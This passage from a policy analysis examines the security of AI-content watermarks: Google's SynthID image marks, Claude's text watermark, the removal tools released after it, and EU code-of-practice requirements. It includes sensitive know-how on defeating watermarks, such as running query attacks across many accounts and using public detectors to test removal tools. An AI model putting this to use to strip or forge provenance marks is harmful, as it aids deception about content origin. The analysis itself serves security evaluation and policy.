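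Their threat model covers attackers who want to remove or forge marks, copy the networks, extract secret keys or tamper with the hidden message. These attackers' access ranges from queries alone to the complete system. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they concentrate on attackers without inside access and try to make large-scale attacks too expensive. They trained the system to tie each mark to its picture, which makes the mark harder to copy to another picture. They also looked for attacks through red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and added the relevant ones to their automated tests.

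That process is partly adaptive, since people searched for attacks on this particular system. But the main published results cover 30 ordinary edits, such as compression, rotation, noise and photo filters, applied to 10,000 photographs, and do not show how well SynthID resisted those attacks. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1% for four rival systems and SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners.

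| Scheme | Edits at random strength | Edits at the most severe setting | Combined edits at the most severe setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% |
| Watermark Anything | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q | 79% | 69% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 27% |

SynthID-O's lead is large, and human raters noticed fewer flaws in its images than in its rivals' images. However, Google chose and tuned the 30 edits while developing SynthID, and the rivals had no such preparation. Gowal and colleagues call the severe settings "worst", but the scores at those settings are still averages over ordinary edits. They also note that neural networks can be more vulnerable to a small rotation than to a large one, so the most severe setting may not be the hardest.

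Kassis and Hengartner's attack often worked on an AI model that uses SynthID, so outsiders have found at least one serious problem. Gowal and colleagues do not describe any programme that invites outsiders to attack the watermark.

Since 7 October, anyone has been able to upload a picture, video or recording to Google's detector website and learn whether it carries a SynthID mark (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Google had previously limited the site to selected testers for more than a year, although people could already check files through its Gemini assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google bars bulk queries.

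Limiting queries slows attackers but may not stop them. In Gesny and Giboulot's study of other watermarks, attackers used 2,000 queries per photograph. If a website allowed each user 100 checks a day, that attack would take 20 days with one account or one day with 20 accounts. That would be quick enough for one valuable fake, though slow for a million pictures.

### What Anthropic has published about its text watermark

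Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its AI model Claude would mark the text it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model often has several suitable next words and uses a random number to choose among them. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Anyone with the key can check whether a text fits the choices the key would have produced.

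This follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than Google's image watermark does, because the general method is public and the secret is a key. But Anthropic has not published the details of its own version.

Anthropic tested whether watermarking affects the quality of Claude's text and reports no effect on its content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google's experiments with SynthID-Text, in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. Anthropic gives no detection rate, false positive rate or minimum length for a reliable result.

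Anthropic says that short passages contain too few word choices to give a clear signal, and that factual statements and computer code often leave little choice of words. It says light editing probably leaves some of the mark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. These limits are the closest Anthropic comes to a threat model, and it describes no outside attack programme.

Forgery here is unusual because someone who wanted to discredit a text as AI-made would not need to break the watermark. Claude marks every word it chooses, so its translation of a person's essay carries the watermark even though the ideas are the person's own. Anthropic warns that a watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved.

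The detector is not public. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, similar groups and some business customers. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. It refers to its commitments under a European code of practice, which allows companies to limit access to text detectors, and does not give security as a reason for the restriction.

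### The removal tools of August 2026

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, developers released software that they said would remove the watermark. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) describes a project with more than 4,500 stars, which users of the software site GitHub give to projects they like. Six days later, *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one tool had more than 14,000 stars.

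Stars show only that people are interested in the software. SC Media reports that nobody could verify the developers' claims because Anthropic had not released its detection methods. Some developers admitted that their software could not yet remove the mark in Claude's choice of words.

Without access to a detector, neither users nor the public could tell whether the tools removed the watermark, so both sides' claims went untested. In the AES competition, by contrast, anyone could use the published designs to check a reported attack. Anthropic could settle the matter without releasing the detector, by running the tools on marked text and publishing the detection rates before and after.

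Some developers also claimed their tools could remove Google's and OpenAI's watermarks. Since October, anyone has been able to test such a claim on a SynthID image by uploading the image before and after running the tool. The same check helps people build removal tools.

### What EU law requires

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. Article 50(2) does not mention attackers or specify how to test a mark.

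Under the current timetable, systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Content already in circulation before 2 August does not need a mark (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*).

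The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission announced it on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply, while others have to convince the authorities another way. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

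Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, separate mandatory measures from optional ones:

| Subject | Mandatory for signatories | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | A watermark and signed metadata for most content; a watermark alone for plain text, except very short text | Fingerprints or logs of what the system produced |
| Ordinary edits | Marks that survive operations such as compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, or paraphrasing | None |
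| Deliberate attacks | An assessment of copying, removal, regeneration and modification | Query limits and frequent updates to the list of threats |
| Testing | Tests before release and regularly afterwards | Independent experts, including red teams |
| Detector | Free access, open to the public if the public may see the content | Restricting text detectors to verified experts |

### Does the code require adaptive attacks?

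The code requires signatories to assess deliberate attacks as well as everyday edits. But each company decides which attacks are plausible threats to its own system. It doesn't have to look for an attack designed for its watermark, or let anyone else look for one. A company could run a standard set of published attacks, like the one in *WAVES*, and reasonably argue that it had met the requirement.

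Bontcheva and colleagues want companies to measure whether the system can detect tampering with a mark. This measure suits forgery and altered messages better than complete removal, which may leave nothing to examine. Companies must also report error rates, which would show removals, but the code sets no maximum error rate and no limit on image damage.

The requirements apply to all of a company's marks together, so a weak watermark could pass if the signed metadata survived the same tests. But metadata is easy to strip, and someone who wants to hide a picture's origin would remove both.

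Companies currently test their watermarks against internal benchmarks, because the EU has not endorsed a common one. They must show their documentation to the authorities on request, but the code does not require them to publish the results. The law may therefore give Google's and Anthropic's customers little information beyond what the companies have already chosen to tell them.

Under the code, common benchmarks are expected to replace internal ones. This would make results comparable, but would also give companies a strong reason to train their watermarks on the official test. The EU could reduce this problem by keeping part of the test secret, or by requiring companies to fund a period of attacks by outsiders as well as the benchmark. The signatories' task force could work on this, and the code encourages signatories to organise red-team exercises.

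NIST, which ran the AES competition, has been less demanding about watermarks than about ciphers. Its 2024 report on synthetic content surveys techniques and discusses deliberate removal and forgery as well as ordinary edits. But the report is not a standard, and it neither sets a test that watermarks must pass nor requires anyone to commission adaptive attacks.

### Should companies publish their detectors?

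Gowal and colleagues give the main reasons for caution. Attackers can remove a mark particularly easily when they have the detector. They can also practise on one published network and then try the same attack on a related private one.

A broken watermark is also hard to repair. A company can update its detector at any time, which may defeat some new attacks, but pictures already in circulation keep their original marks. If the weakness lies in the encoder, every picture it has marked stays exposed. The company can introduce a new encoder for future pictures, but it must still detect the old marks, and Gowal and colleagues warn that a new version may inherit the old one's weakness.

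The first argument for publishing detectors is that secrecy has achieved little so far. Several of the successful attacks described earlier needed no detector, and entrants in the black-box track of Erasing the Invisible removed most marks without being told which schemes had been used. Keeping a detector private prevents honest researchers from testing it thoroughly, while a determined attacker may find another way to defeat the watermark. Secrecy does still make a difference, because Gesny and Giboulot's attackers could defeat neural watermarks with far smaller changes when they had the detector.

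Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a watermark should not depend on hiding its detector. But most image watermarks have no separate key that a company could hide instead. If a scheme has a key, the company can publish everything else and run the keyed step on its own machines. It cannot let the public download a complete detector, because the detector would contain the key.

The difficulty of repairing a watermark is also a reason to test it earlier. Ciphers have the same problem, since someone who recorded encrypted messages can read them once the cipher fails. Cryptographers therefore attack a design for years before anyone relies on it. Google announced SynthID in August 2023, more than two years before Gowal and colleagues published their account of it. Outside attacks would have been most useful before Google released the first marked picture.

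European rules are already making some information public. By 2 February 2027, signatories to the code must make their watermark detectors work together in some way. One permitted method is to put a publicly readable signal in each file that shows which detector to use. This would help ordinary users, but attackers could also use the signal to learn which scheme they face.

### Options between secrecy and publication

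Companies could give the detector to vetted testers. The code already requires signatories to give independent researchers free access with no limit on the number of queries, which is enough for many adaptive attacks. But this access is for checking where content came from, and the code does not give researchers a right to attack the watermark or publish what they find. Without that right, their work might persuade as few people as the private review of SKIPJACK did.

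A company could also train a second watermark with the same design, release it in full as a test copy, and keep the version it uses private. Outsiders could then study the design without receiving the actual detector. If their attacks also worked on the private version, the company would know that keeping the weights secret offered little protection. Attackers would learn this too, so the test would be safest before the company starts marking content.

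Keyed designs would allow more openness, but changing the key raises the risk of false positives, because the detector has to check an image of unknown origin against every key the company has used. With ten keys and a false positive rate of 0.01% for each, the overall rate could be as high as 0.1%. Keeping the overall rate at 0.01% would require a stricter threshold for each key, so the detector would miss more damaged marks.

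Companies can also limit the harm from a successful attack. Gowal and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint of each generated picture and accepting a watermark as genuine only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. A forger would then have to defeat both the watermark and the fingerprint check. But storage costs rise with every picture, and a larger database produces more false matches, so the company might have to delete old fingerprints, and the pictures they came from would lose the extra protection.
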